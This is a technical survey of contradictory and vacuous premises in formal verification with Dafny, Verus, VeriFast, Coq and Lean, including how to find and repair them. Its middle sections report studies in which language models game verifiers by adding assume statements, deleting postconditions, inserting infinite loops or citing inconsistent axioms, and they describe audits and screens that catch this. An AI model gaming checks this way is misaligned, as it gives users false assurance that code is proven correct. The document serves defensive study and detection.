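This repair is right if `mm` increments `kk`. If `mm` only reads `kk`, the postcondition is wrong instead. After the repair, callers can no longer assume that `kk` keeps its old value, and a method marked `pure` can't call `mm`.

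Axioms that describe a function case by case can overlap. In this Boogie example, both apply to a parcel that weighs exactly 10 kg, so its fee would have to be both 5 and 9:

```
// before
function Fee(w: int): int;
axiom (forall w: int :: w <= 10 ==> Fee(w) == 5);
axiom (forall w: int :: w >= 10 ==> Fee(w) == 9);

// after
function Fee(w: int): int { if w <= 10 then 5 else 9 }
```

The definition can't introduce a contradiction, but it can still be wrong, for instance if the price list charges 9 from 10 kg upwards.

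For an unproved lemma, the best repair is to have the verifier prove it. A developer might have written this one to show that repeated halving ends:

```dafny
// before
lemma {:axiom} HalfIsSmaller(n: int)
  ensures n / 2 < n

// after
lemma HalfIsSmaller(n: int)
  requires n > 0
  ensures n / 2 < n
{
}
```

For $n = 0$, the old lemma states that $0 < 0$. If the developer removes `{:axiom}` and adds the empty body before adding the premise `n > 0`, the proof fails, revealing that a premise is missing. With the premise, the proof needs only simple arithmetic, and Dafny checks `n > 0` at every call.

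### What to verify again

A repair changes the premises of other proofs, so the verifier has to repeat those proofs:

| Repaired statement | What to verify again |
|---|---|
| Precondition | The function's body and every call to it |
| Postcondition or list of modified variables | The function's body, if it has one, and every function that calls it |
| Lemma | The lemma's own proof and everything that calls it |
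| Axiom | Everything in its scope; in Lean, the theorems that depend on it |

Earlier proofs in this range are no longer reliable, even for goals that are obviously true, because the solver may have proved those goals from the contradiction. If a function turns out not to meet its contract and a developer corrects the contract, every caller needs a new proof too. If a caller's contract then has to change, its own callers need new proofs, and so on until no more contracts change.

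Why3's *Getting Started* describes a command for this work, `why3 replay`, which reruns all the stored proofs and reports any differences from the stored results.

Some proofs will probably fail after the repair, even if the repair was correct. If a goal is false, as with the assertion about `xs[i]`, the contradiction had been hiding a bug in the code or its specification. If the goal is true, its proof lacks a fact that the contradiction made unnecessary, such as a loop invariant. The developer should supply and prove that fact, because adding an assume statement to make the failure go away could bring the contradiction back.

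The developer also needs to rerun the smoke tests, but a pass shows even less than usual here. OpenJML's documentation warns that a feasible program point may be reachable for fewer inputs than the programmer expects. If someone tries to repair the booking function by raising `Limit` to `n <= 10`, the group branch becomes reachable for exactly ten people, and the smoke test passes. A group of twelve still can't book, and the verifier still excludes that case. The developer can catch this by testing a typical input. In OpenJML, they can write `if (n == 12)` in the group branch and place the annotation `reachable` inside it, so that the tool reports an error if no execution gets there.

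## Contradictions in generated code and proofs

Nobody seems to have measured how often verified code written by language models contains contradictions. A limited search, mainly of papers on Dafny and Verus, found no study that ran smoke tests or goal-use checks on a set of generated programs and reported how many failed. Ye and colleagues' audit of the Vero benchmark comes closest. It found 6 jointly unsatisfiable groups of specifications in 43 projects, but these were in the benchmark, not in the agents' solutions.

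What studies do report are two other quantities, added assumptions and missing or weak postconditions, and it is easy to mistake either for a contradiction rate. Take a method that should return the larger of two integers:

```dafny
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (m: int)
  ensures m >= a && m >= b
  ensures m == a || m == b
```

A language model could get the wrong body `m := a` past the verifier in three ways:

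- It adds `assume a >= b`. This assumption is consistent. The verifier disregards calls such as `Max(3, 5)`, but the proof is real for all calls in which `a` is at least `b`.
- It adds `assume a > b` and, further down, `assume b > a`. No values satisfy both, so the proof is vacuous for every call.
- It cuts the postconditions down to `m >= a`. The proof is real and needs no assumption, but the contract now permits the result 3 for `Max(3, 5)`.

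Only the second case is a contradiction. A count of added assumptions includes it along with many harmless or unproved statements, and a count of weak postconditions omits it. A contradiction may also come from the axioms given to the language model with the task.

### Assumptions added to Verus proofs

*Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes VeruSyn, a pipeline that produces training data for Verus. In it, fine-tuned versions of the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct write Rust programs with their specifications and proofs. The paper reports that fine-tuned models, especially small ones, tend to "cheat", meaning that Verus reports success although the proof doesn't establish what it should. VeruSyn therefore screens the proofs automatically. The paper says that without this filter, each round of training would make the model cheat more.

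Most often, the models changed the specification. In one example, the model deleted the keyword that introduces a lemma's postconditions, so the facts the lemma was supposed to prove became preconditions and nothing was left to prove. VeruSyn catches such changes by hashing each function's specification before and after and comparing the hashes.

The screen also rejects a proof that contains trusted constructs, such as assume statements or axioms, that the input program didn't have. The paper's example is a function that checks whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. Its loop returns "no" as soon as it finds a number too large. After the loop, the model's code assumes that every number is below the threshold, then returns "yes".

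That assumption is true, because if the loop finishes without returning, no number was too large. The program is correct and lacks only a loop invariant that would let Verus prove it. A smoke test placed after the assumption would pass, since the proof contains an added assumption and not a contradiction. The screen should still reject the proof, because Verus would also have accepted a false assumption.

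In a third kind of cheating, the premises do become contradictory, although the code contains no assumption. The model placed an infinite loop before the end of a function, so Verus could prove any postcondition, and a smoke test after the loop would fail. Newer versions of Verus prevent this by requiring a proof that every loop ends.

The paper reports that the models generated 43.2 million programs, of which 14.7 million remained after duplicates were removed. Verus accepted 7.7 million of these, and 6.9 million remained after Verus was updated. These figures don't separate proofs that failed verification from proofs that the screen rejected, so neither the rate of added assumptions nor the rate of contradictions can be calculated from them.

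### Counts for a linked list

Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, count assumptions. They had language models write Verus specifications and proofs for doubly linked lists, in which each element points to the next and previous elements. Such lists are hard to verify because changing one link can affect whether the whole list is well formed.

In one experiment, Claude worked on a list that stores its elements in an array. An early version of the proof contained 75 assume statements. With prompting from the user, Claude removed 17, then 44, then 3 of them, leaving 11. Verus reported "45 verified, 0 errors" for this final version, in the same format it uses for a proof with no assumptions.

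The 11 remaining assumptions all relate the number of steps it takes to reach an element by following the links to the element's position in the abstract sequence. Such assumptions are easy to get wrong. Suppose one of them put the element reached after $k$ steps at position $k + 1$. For $k = 0$, the first element would be at position 1. If the definition of the sequence puts it at position 0, then $0 = 1$ follows and every later goal is provable. With $k$ in place of $k + 1$, the assumption would be true. Counting assumptions doesn't distinguish the two versions, and Antoneac and colleagues don't report a test that would.

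They then packaged what they had learned into written instructions for AI agents and tried these on three implementations of the list:

| Implementation | AI model | Assume statements | Axioms | Lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 612 |
| Array | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 2,259 |
| Array | Claude 4.8 Max, different prompt | 0 | 0 | 1,539 |
| Array | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 1,122 |
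| Rust's standard library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 485 |
| SlotMap library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 762 |

Each row of the table covers one generated file from one run, so the table can't support a ranking of the models. It does show why counting assume statements is not enough. The last two files have no assume statements, but they treat most or all operations that change the list as trusted functions, and any of those functions' contracts could contain a contradiction. The only axiom in the fourth file covers `link`, which joins neighboring elements and which almost everything else depends on.

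The two files without any assumptions or axioms also differ, and the longer one proves much less. It shows that every element is reachable but establishes little about order. Antoneac and colleagues rate the precision of its postconditions about order as low and that of the shorter file's as high.

The strength of the contracts also affects how many assumptions a proof needs. Before using Claude, Antoneac and colleagues verified the array version by hand with only 9 assume statements and 3 axioms, compared with Claude's 75, but they had deliberately chosen weak contracts that covered little more than valid indices. Assumption counts are comparable only if the proofs establish the same thing.

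### Changed contracts in VeriFast code

VeriFast verifies programs in C and other languages using separation logic, in which a contract states which memory locations a function owns. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked language models to supply the specifications needed to verify 303 C functions from 60 programs. They tried ten models in pilot studies and used the best three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, for the full study.

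VeriFast accepted 31.4% of the results, but this verification success rate measures none of the three quantities. A more relevant measure is how often the models preserved the meaning of the given contracts. Fan and colleagues found by manual inspection that the models did so for 92% of preconditions and postconditions, and preserved the meaning of the C code in 91.0% of cases. In the roughly 8% of cases where the contract no longer described the same behavior, it may have guaranteed less, required more, or required something impossible. The percentage does not separate these possibilities.

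Separation logic makes it easy to write a contradictory precondition whose parts each look fine on their own. If a precondition gives a function separate ownership of `x->next` and `y->next`, it implies that `x` and `y` are different, because a function cannot own the same location twice. Adding `x == y` makes the precondition unsatisfiable. As with other impossible preconditions, only a reachable call would reveal the contradiction.

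Fan and colleagues also analyzed errors in functions that failed to verify, and traced 94% of them to poor knowledge of VeriFast and its logic. A function whose proof was vacuous because of a contradiction would have passed verification, so this analysis would not have included it.

### An audit that overrules the verifier

Training that rewards a language model for every program the verifier accepts also rewards programs that pass because of an added assumption or a weakened contract. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, the source of the transcript in which a model inserted `assume false`, tries to prevent this by auditing each submission in addition to running the verifier. The audit has two parts. The specification check requires the contracts to match the given ones exactly. The proof check looks for constructs that make the verifier accept an obligation without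 proving it, except those already in the task as given.

The score combines both results:

$$s = \Omega - 1.0\,[\text{contract changed}] - 3.0\,[\text{proof check failed}] + 2.0\,[\text{verified and audit passed}]$$

Here $\Omega$, between 0 and 1, is the weighted share of required proof obligations that the submission meets, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A complete and honest proof scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A program that verifies only because the model weakened the contract scores at most 0. A program that assumes what it should prove scores at most $-2$, which is lower than the $-1.5$ for submitting nothing.

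Qwen models trained this way verified 93.5% of the held-out code-generation tasks in DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs, up from 66.1% before training. On SWE-Proof, which requires verifying Python programs with Nagini, the rate rose from 56.3% to 100%. The share of real software issues the models resolved, judged by each project's own tests, rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. These percentages measure success at the task, so they don't show the rate of audit rejections, or how often a model tried to cheat or made contradictory assumptions.

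The audit doesn't specifically check for contradictions. If the contracts given with a task are already contradictory, a model that returns them unchanged passes the specification check and can get the full score for any code.

Partial credit may also reward a contradictory loop invariant, which fails only on entry to the loop. Suppose a task in which the model has to write only the annotations has two open invariant obligations, with weight 1.0, and two open postconditions, with weight 0.5. With a single failure, on entry,

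$$\Omega = \frac{1.0 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \cdot 1}{1.0 + 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

whereas a submission without any annotations would get 0. Judging by the formula, the contradictory invariant earns two thirds of a point unless the training environment screens for it separately. It can't earn the bonus for full verification, because the failure on entry remains, and this limits the damage.

### Missing and weak postconditions in Dafny code

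The most striking figures on generated code come from Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*. They reproduced an earlier method in which a language model writes a solution in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. The model was Claude Opus 4.7, with ten attempts at each problem:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted, with any postcondition | Accepted, with a postcondition that names a specification predicate or function |
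|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 1,625 (99.1%) | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 2,217 (97.2%) | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 9,731 (92.2%) | 10.9% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the last two columns are shares of the accepted samples. On HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, Dafny accepted almost every sample, but 94.7% of those it accepted had no postcondition. For these programs, Dafny had proved, for example, that array accesses are in range and loops end, but not that the result is right, because nothing in the program defined a right result.

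The 1.9% is the share of samples in which at least one postcondition mentions a predicate or function from a separate specification file, which Vempaty and colleagues check by looking for the name. A good contract may not mention one. For example, `ensures r == 2 * x` names no predicate but may be exactly what the problem asks for. Contracts that pass the check can also be useless. In one of the paper's examples, the predicate `MaxCorrect` accepts any result that isn't negative, so a method may return 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7.

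These figures do not show a contradiction rate of 98.1%, because a missing postcondition removes a proof goal without adding a false premise. If someone added a correct postcondition to one of these samples and the code was wrong, Dafny would presumably reject it, but it would not if the premises were contradictory. The two faults also need different repairs, since smoke testing will not reveal a missing postcondition.

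Much of the gap may come from the prompt. Its example contains a test method without a postcondition or body, followed by a main method full of test cases, and most of the generated programs have the same structure. Many of them are also correct. On HumanEval, 1,519 of the 1,640 attempts passed the benchmark's own tests. At least 106 accepted samples therefore did not pass those tests, and at least 355 did not pass the stricter HumanEval+ tests.

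Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, which requires every verified component to have a postcondition that refers to the specification. It too uses Claude Opus 4.7 and Dafny, but it produces Rust code. On a Rust version of the MBPP benchmark, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On LeetCode-style problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did.

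Each of these 353 programs passed the verifier but failed a test. Weak postconditions could explain this, as could errors in the translation to Rust, in the code that runs the tests or in the tests themselves. A contradiction would also let wrong code verify, so these programs would be a good place to start looking for contradictions.

Passing the tests doesn't show that the contract is right either. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed the tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed a set of checks on the contract. One check turns the postcondition into a program that must accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones. A contradictory postcondition would fail this check because it rejects every output, but an over-strict one would also fail by rejecting some correct outputs, and a weak one would fail by accepting some incorrect ones. The 59.3% that failed are therefore again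 a mixture of faults.

### Test expectations that could hide a contradiction

The test cases in those main methods use Dafny's `expect` statement. When the program runs, `expect` checks its condition and stops the program if the condition is false. During verification, Dafny doesn't prove the condition but assumes it, so for the verifier it works like an assume statement. An expectation that is wrong can then contradict what Dafny already knows:

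```dafny
method Next(x: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r == x + 1
{ r := x + 1; }

method Main() {
  var r := Next(3);
  expect r == 5;
  assert 1 == 2;    // verifies
}
```

The postcondition of `Next` gives $r = 4$ and the expectation gives $r = 5$. If the model had left out the postcondition, Dafny would have no facts about the value of `r`, so $r = 5$ would be a consistent assumption and the assertion would fail. The missing postconditions in the HumanEval samples therefore make this kind of contradiction less likely. If the model does write postconditions, as a reviewer would want, a wrong test case in the same file can make proofs vacuous.

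Contradictions can also arise without postconditions. Dafny can use the body of a function, unlike that of a method, in verification, so a wrong expectation about a function's value can contradict its definition. Two expectations can also contradict each other.

The damage is limited to `Main`, because Dafny verifies each method separately. For instance, Dafny could accept a later call in `Main` that doesn't meet its precondition. The program would stop at the wrong expectation when run, but a pipeline that only calls the verifier never runs it. Vempaty and colleagues write that acceptance shows the assumed tests to be "consistent enough to admit a local method-body proof". Acceptance can't show this, since contradictory tests would make a proof easier. They don't report checking the expectations for contradictions, though Dafny's option `--warn-contradictory-assumptions` would be a simple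 way to do so.

### An axiom of false in a Coq library

The one exact count of proofs that relied on a known contradiction comes from *Graph2Tac* (2024), in which Blaauwbroek, Olšák and colleagues trained a graph neural network, not a language model, to find proofs in Coq. After finishing their tests, they discovered that three of the Coq packages they had tested on contained inconsistent axioms.

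In the package tlc, an axiom called `skip_axiom` directly asserts false. An axiom in the package haskell provides an element of any type. In Coq, a proof of a statement is an element of a type, so this includes a proof of false. In the package hott, an axiom provides an element of an empty type. Developers of such packages use these axioms during development to skip a proof temporarily or for special logical purposes, and don't intend them for use in finished theorems.

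The main version of the network used `skip_axiom` to prove 192 of 500 theorems sampled from tlc (38.4%), with a limit of five minutes per theorem. The theorems are presumably true, since they come from a library that people use, but the 192 proofs don't show that they are. Blaauwbroek and colleagues left tlc out of their main comparison.

A second version of the network, which was also given the names of definitions, used the same axiom in only 5 of the 500 proofs. A third, which was not trained on definitions, used it in 25. No solver used the axioms in the other two packages in more than 7.5% of the sampled theorems. Because rates differ so much between versions of the same network, it is risky to assume that one AI system's rate applies to another.

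Blaauwbroek and colleagues could get an exact count of these cases because Coq shows which axioms each proof uses. In Dafny or Verus, the proofs would just have succeeded. The network found contradictions that were already in the files and added no assumptions of its own, so a check for new assumptions would have passed all 192 proofs.

### What a ban on keywords misses

Many pipelines search generated code for words such as `assume` and `axiom` and reject any program that contains them. This check is easy to run and catches the most common cases. *TLA-Verus* (2026), a study of AI agents that write Verus proofs, shows why the search must include proof bodies. Its tool for comparing specifications ignores them by design, so that agents can prove lemmas in any way they like. The tool would therefore miss an assumption inside a proof body, so a separate check is needed to catch it.

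Even a search of the whole file can miss a trusted construct, because programming languages often let code import it under another name or generate it with a macro. It is safer to check the program after the compiler has resolved names and expanded macros. The check also needs to cover attributes and options, because some of them exclude part of a program from verification without adding any assumption.

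Other faults involve no trusted construct at all:

- The precondition of a function that nothing calls may be contradictory.
- A loop or a recursive function may never end, in a tool that doesn't demand a proof that it does.
- The postcondition may be unchanged while a definition it depends on has changed. If a method promises `Sorted(a)` and the model redefines `Sorted` as true, the promise is empty.
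- The contradiction may come from a library or from the original specification, as in tlc.

A ban also rejects legitimate code, because facts about hardware and external libraries have to enter a proof as assumptions. VeruSyn's list of suspicious constructs even includes `assert(false)`, even though Verus has to prove it and ordinary proofs by contradiction use it. Rejecting a good proof does little harm when generating training data, since the pipeline can generate another. In a real project, someone would have to rewrite the proof or make an exception.

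Keyword checks work best when the language model has little room to add premises. Barring verifier bugs, the generated part can't add a contradiction if the contracts and the definitions they use are fixed, every new function and lemma has a proved body, every loop and recursion provably ends, and the program contains no new trusted construct. Any remaining contradiction was already in the specification, the libraries or the tool. This guarantee is lost if the model also writes the contracts, because it could give a function an impossible precondition, which may go unnoticed if nothing calls the function.

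### A screening order for generated code

When a language model has written or changed a program, it makes sense to start with checks that are easy to run and give a definite answer, and leave those that need human thought for last.

The first step is to compare the program with the original. The comparison should cover contracts, the definitions they use, and everything the verifier accepts without proof, including assume statements, axioms and contracts of trusted functions. It should also cover annotations that suppress warnings, such as Dafny's `{:contradiction}`, because a model can silence a later check by adding one. Anything new should go to a reviewer or back to the model. The workflow in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) protects contracts this way once people have reviewed them. If the model wrote the contracts, there is no original, and a reviewer has to compare them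 with the written requirements.

The same workflow tests candidate loop invariants before anyone tries to prove them, by running the program and checking each candidate against the states the program reaches. A contradictory invariant fails this check as soon as the program reaches the loop.

The next step is to run smoke tests, which can find contradictions that were there before the model started. Generated code needs them in the usual places and also after `expect` statements and after loops, which may never end. If a smoke test fails, running it again on the original program shows whether the model introduced the contradiction. A contradiction already in the original program is more urgent because it may also affect proofs written by people.

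Goal-use warnings are worth checking once the proofs succeed, since they can catch contradictions that smoke tests miss. For generated Dafny code, `--warn-redundant-assumptions` is also useful because it can point to a missing postcondition, by far the most common gap in the HumanEval samples. For Lean, *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) uses a check similar to goal-use warnings, replacing a theorem's goal and testing whether the old proof still works.

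Any new axiom or trusted contract that passes these checks and that the project needs should come with a witness. The witness is a model of all the axioms together or, for a trusted function, a simple implementation that provably meets the contract. The language model can write the witness because the verifier checks it, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the language model. If the language model can't produce a witness, a person should review the axiom or contract before anyone relies on the proof.

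Claude's file for the standard library's linked list states the operations' contracts as eight axioms, with no proof that the operations can behave as the axioms describe. For the array version, Claude produced a complete proof without any assumptions. If someone restated the eight contracts for the array version and proved them there, that would show that the contracts are consistent, but not that the standard library's code meets them.

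## Contradictory hypotheses in formalized theorems

Language models also translate mathematics into the languages of proof assistants such as Lean, a task called autoformalization. The same model or another one then looks for a proof. Lean's kernel checks the proof but not whether the translation is accurate. If the translated theorem has hypotheses that nothing can satisfy, the theorem is vacuously true, and the kernel correctly accepts a proof of it.

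Xin, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeek-Prover*, give an example that their model generated:

```lean
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z^2 = -1 ∧ z^3 = -1 ∧ z^6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) :
    θ = 5 * Real.pi / 3
```

The hypothesis `h₀` asserts three equations for every complex number $z$. For $z = 1$, the first is $1 = -1$, so the statement has a one-line proof from `h₀`. Without `h₀`, the statement would be false, because the tangent of $5\pi/3$ is $-\sqrt{3}$, not $2\sqrt{3}$.

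A theorem with contradictory hypotheses is true, and like a function with a contradictory precondition, it does no damage elsewhere because its hypotheses can never all be met. `#print axioms` shows nothing unusual, because the contradiction is in a hypothesis rather than an axiom. Trying to use the theorem could expose the mistake, but nobody applies a benchmark problem or the final theorem of a project to anything else, just as no other code calls a program's entry point.

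### Replacing the goal

Mei and Douglas, in *Beyond LLM Judge*, look for such theorems in finished proofs. They are translating the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF), a large reference work on special functions, into Lean. Language models compare each Lean statement with its source, and where possible a program evaluates the formula at sample points. Once a proof exists, a vacuity check replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque proposition and tests whether the old proof still compiles. On a small example, the replacement looks like this:

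```lean
theorem original (n : Int) (h₁ : n < 0) (h₂ : n > 0) : n = 7 := by
  exfalso
  omega

opaque VacQ : Prop

theorem replaced (n : Int) (h₁ : n < 0) (h₂ : n > 0) : VacQ := by
  exfalso
  omega
```

The command `exfalso` changes the goal to false, and `omega` proves it from the two hypotheses by arithmetic. `VacQ` is opaque to Lean, so a proof of it can't use anything about the conclusion. A proof that still compiles would work for any conclusion, including false. Dafny's core analysis uses the same idea, but it examines what the solver used, while this check reruns an existing proof.

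The result therefore depends on how the proof is written. Suppose the conclusion is `n = 7 ∧ n = 8`, and the proof splits it into its two halves and derives false in each. `VacQ` can't be split, so with it as the goal the proof no longer compiles and the check misses the contradiction. The check also misses any contradiction that the proof doesn't use.

A second part of the vacuity check tests whether Lean's simplest proof methods, such as `rfl` and `simp`, prove the theorem immediately. It looks for statements that are empty for other reasons, even if their hypotheses are consistent. *Lean-GAP* (2026) lists several, such as a theorem whose conclusion is `True`, or one whose central concept the translator defined as `True`.

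### The zeros of the Fresnel integral

Mei and Douglas built the check after finding a contradiction in their own library. It concerns the Fresnel integral

$$C(z) = \int_0^z \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2} t^2\right) dt$$

which has infinitely many zeros $z_n = x_n + i y_n$ in the first quadrant of the complex plane, where both parts are positive. The DLMF numbers them by increasing absolute value and gives approximations for large $n$. With $\lambda = \sqrt{4n - 1}$, the leading terms are

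$$x_n \approx \lambda, \qquad y_n \approx \frac{\ln(\pi \lambda)}{\pi \lambda}$$

The Lean version makes four assumptions about a sequence `z`:

- `hzero`: every member is a zero of $C$.
- `hquad`: every member lies in the first quadrant.
- `hmono`: the real parts strictly increase.
- `hall`: every zero in the first quadrant appears in the sequence.

The translation orders the zeros by real part and not by absolute value. This looks harmless, since the approximations show $x_n$ growing with $n$. But the four assumptions contradict one another:

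1. As $n$ grows, $y_n$ approaches 0. The approximations put one zero near $20 + 0.07i$ (for $n = 100$) and another near $200 + 0.01i$ (for $n = 10{,}000$).
2. The function has a mirror symmetry. If $x + iy$ is a zero, so is $y + ix$. There are therefore also zeros near $0.07 + 20i$ and $0.01 + 200i$.
3. These mirror images lie in the first quadrant, so by `hall` they are in the sequence. Their real parts come as close to 0 as one likes.
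4. By `hmono`, the first member of the sequence has the smallest real part of all, and by `hquad` this real part is positive. Some mirror image has a smaller one.

Replacing "real part" with "absolute value" in `hmono` would not be enough, because a zero and its mirror image have the same absolute value and a strictly increasing sequence can't contain both. A repair also has to keep only one zero of each pair, for example by requiring the real part to be larger than the imaginary part in both `hquad` and `hall`.

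The proof compiled without errors, and the model that compared the Lean statement with its source rated the translation faithful. So did all the methods that Mei and Douglas used for comparison: GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 as judges; LeanScorer, which rates a statement part by part; and FormalAlign, a model trained to score translations. Only the vacuity check flagged the theorem. But a review of the proof had already found the contradiction, and the check was a response to it, so the case isn't an independent test of the check. It does show that judges can miss a contradiction that goal replacement catches.

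### Flags and false alarms

Mei and Douglas also ran the vacuity check on three existing datasets. ProofNet contains undergraduate exercises, Beyond Compilation contains university-level theorems, and RLM25 contains statements from six research projects. Experts reviewed the flags on statements that a dataset labels correct. RLM25 has no labels, so all its flags went to review:

| Dataset | Statements | Flags | Already labeled incorrect | New defects | False alarms |
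|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond Compilation | 351 | 23 | 12 | 1 | 10 |
| ProofNet | 367 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| RLM25 | 621 | 12 | – | 4 | 8 |

Of the 26 flags that needed review, 21 were false alarms. Mei and Douglas made the check strict on purpose and attribute false alarms to legitimate definitions and routine proofs that look trivial.

The first two rows don't measure contradictory hypotheses. Goal replacement needs a finished proof, and these datasets have none, so only the test for trivial proofs could run. In *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026), for example, every system had to end its statements with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. For RLM25, Mei and Douglas don't say which part of the check raised the 12 flags or whether any of the 4 defects was a contradiction.

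They also planted impossible hypotheses in 20 statements from their own library. The vacuity check flagged none of them. Back-translation, in which one model turns the Lean code into English and another compares the result with the source, flagged all 20. GPT-5.5 also flagged all 20, and Opus 4.6 flagged 19. The vacuity check's failure is probably not surprising, because the original proof still reaches the real conclusion without using the added hypothesis, and no one had written a proof that exploits the contradiction.

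The language models' success is weak evidence that they would handle harder cases, because a hypothesis planted to be impossible is easier to recognize than the conflict in the Fresnel theorem, which requires knowing a symmetry of the function. Goal replacement does not require the reviewer to have this kind of insight, because the proof supplies it. It is also cheap, since the vacuity check made no calls to a language model, whereas the numerical check cost about 20 cents per statement.

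All the checks together let fewer incorrect statements through than any single judge. In the DLMF dataset, 5 of the 105 statements they accepted were incorrect (4.8%), compared with 28 of 178 (15.7%) for GPT-5.5 alone. However, they also flagged 45.1% of the correct statements.

### An audit of five benchmarks

Most benchmark problems come without a proof, so an auditor must search for a contradiction directly. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, did this for miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench. For a theorem with hypotheses $H$, their vacuity checker tries to prove $\neg H$ with `omega` and `simp`. Another checker looks for a counterexample by trying small values, such as the integers from $-10$ to 10. A third looks for declared axioms.

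The audit covered 13 versions of the five benchmarks, with 10,318 entries in total. Forks count separately, so the same problem can appear several times, and the totals aren't error rates. The checkers produced 4,833 findings, many of them warnings about things like a possible division by zero. Of these, 398 carry a certificate, meaning that a machine can confirm the fault:

| Certified finding | Number |
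|---|---|
| Declared axiom | 199 |
| Counterexample | 79 |
| Everything else, including vacuous theorems | about 120 |

The last number is the remainder after subtracting the other two, because Ammanamanchi and colleagues don't list vacuous theorems separately and omit some smaller categories. The number of certified contradictions is therefore probably no more than about 120 and could be much lower. The two versions of FormalMATH in the audit account for 91 of the 120.

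The 199 axioms, all in ProverBench, are a different fault from contradictory hypotheses. A prover can cite such an axiom instead of proving anything, whether or not the axiom is true. One example states that $-1 < -a/(1+a)$ whenever $-1 < a$, which is true because the right side equals $-1 + 1/(1+a)$. Quoting 398 as the number of contradictory theorems would overstate it by at least a factor of three.

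The search also misses many flawed statements. The checkers certified 5 counterexamples in the original ProofNet, but *Ground False* (2026), an audit of 367 ProofNet statements, found that 104 (28%) are mathematically false. Another 100 are unfaithful to the source without being false. A theorem with contradictory hypotheses would belong to this second group, because it is vacuously true.

One contradiction that Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe in detail comes from an earlier version of CombiBench, which has since corrected it. The problem is about an infinite word $W$ made of the letters a and b, with minimal period $N > 2^n$. The Lean version had these hypotheses:

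```lean
(hN  : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW  : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬ Function.Periodic W N')
```

The last one should express that no smaller number is also a period. But it covers $N' = 0$, and every word has period 0, because shifting a word by nothing leaves it unchanged:

1. Since $n \ge 1$, the first hypothesis gives $N > 2$, so $0 < N$.
2. By `hW'`, $W$ does not have period 0.
3. By definition, $W$ has period 0 if $W(z + 0) = W(z)$ for all $z$, which is true.

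A prover model found this contradiction and used it to "solve" the olympiad problem in a few lines. Requiring $0 < N' < N$ fixes the hypothesis. Like the `Count` axioms in *ACSL by Example*, the hypothesis was wrong only for values just outside those its author had in mind. `omega` doesn't find the contradiction because that requires choosing $N' = 0$, and `omega` doesn't try values in hypotheses that begin with "for all".

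In another example, numbers $a_1 < a_2 < \dots < a_n$ are arranged in a circle, so $a_{n+1} = a_1$. The translation required the whole list, including the repeated number at the end, to be strictly increasing. If the list has two or more entries, the last must then be both larger than the first and equal to it.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to find errors of this kind. They grouped contradictory premises with other mistranslations, such as wrong connectives. In this category, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.18 and GPT-5.2 had 0.15. (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real, and the best score is 1.) This was the worst category for Sonnet and close to the worst for GPT-5.2, so the perfect result on planted contradictions doesn't seem to carry over to real ones.

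### Filters for training data

Contradictory hypotheses matter even more in training data, because every proof that exploits one becomes an example for the next model. Xin and colleagues filtered them out in 2024. They collected 869,659 mathematics problems from the web and had their model translate them into Lean. The model then tried to prove each statement with its conclusion replaced by `False`. If it succeeded, they discarded the statement. In the tangent example, the model only had to apply `h₀` to 1 to prove `False`.

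This is a smoke test with a language model in place of the solver. A second filter removed statements that the model rated as fair or poor, and 712,073 statements remained after both filters. Xin and colleagues don't report how many the hypothesis filter removed. That number can't be calculated from the two totals, because the difference between them also includes statements removed by the second filter and any problems that the model failed to translate.

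At least 20% of the remaining statements were still incorrect, so the pipeline searched for proofs of each statement and its negation in parallel and stopped when it found either. Xin and colleagues write that a proof of one shows the other to be unprovable, but this holds only if the hypotheses are consistent. The negated version keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion, so with contradictory hypotheses both versions are provable. Whichever proof the model finds first goes into the training data. If the search tried to prove both versions even after one succeeded, finding both proofs would reveal the contradiction, as in the "deeper" mode of Why3's smoke detector.

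Some newer systems rely on a language model's judgment instead of a proof of false. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) contains a prompt that lists contradictory hypotheses as a sign that a goal is "practically unprovable". Its example has the hypotheses $n = 0$ and $n = 1$ and the goal $n + 1 = 2$. But any goal follows from these hypotheses, and this one follows from $n = 1$ alone. In the middle of a proof, a contradiction is often useful because it shows that a case can't occur. A contradiction is a defect only if it is in the theorem's hypotheses, so a filter should test the statement before the proof begins.

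In *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026), an agent called a refuter starts by assuming that a proposed statement is false, vacuous or wrong in scope. It tries degenerate cases and the endpoints of intervals, where the CombiBench hypothesis went wrong. Where possible, it writes its counterexample as Lean code, and another agent reruns the code before anyone changes the statement.

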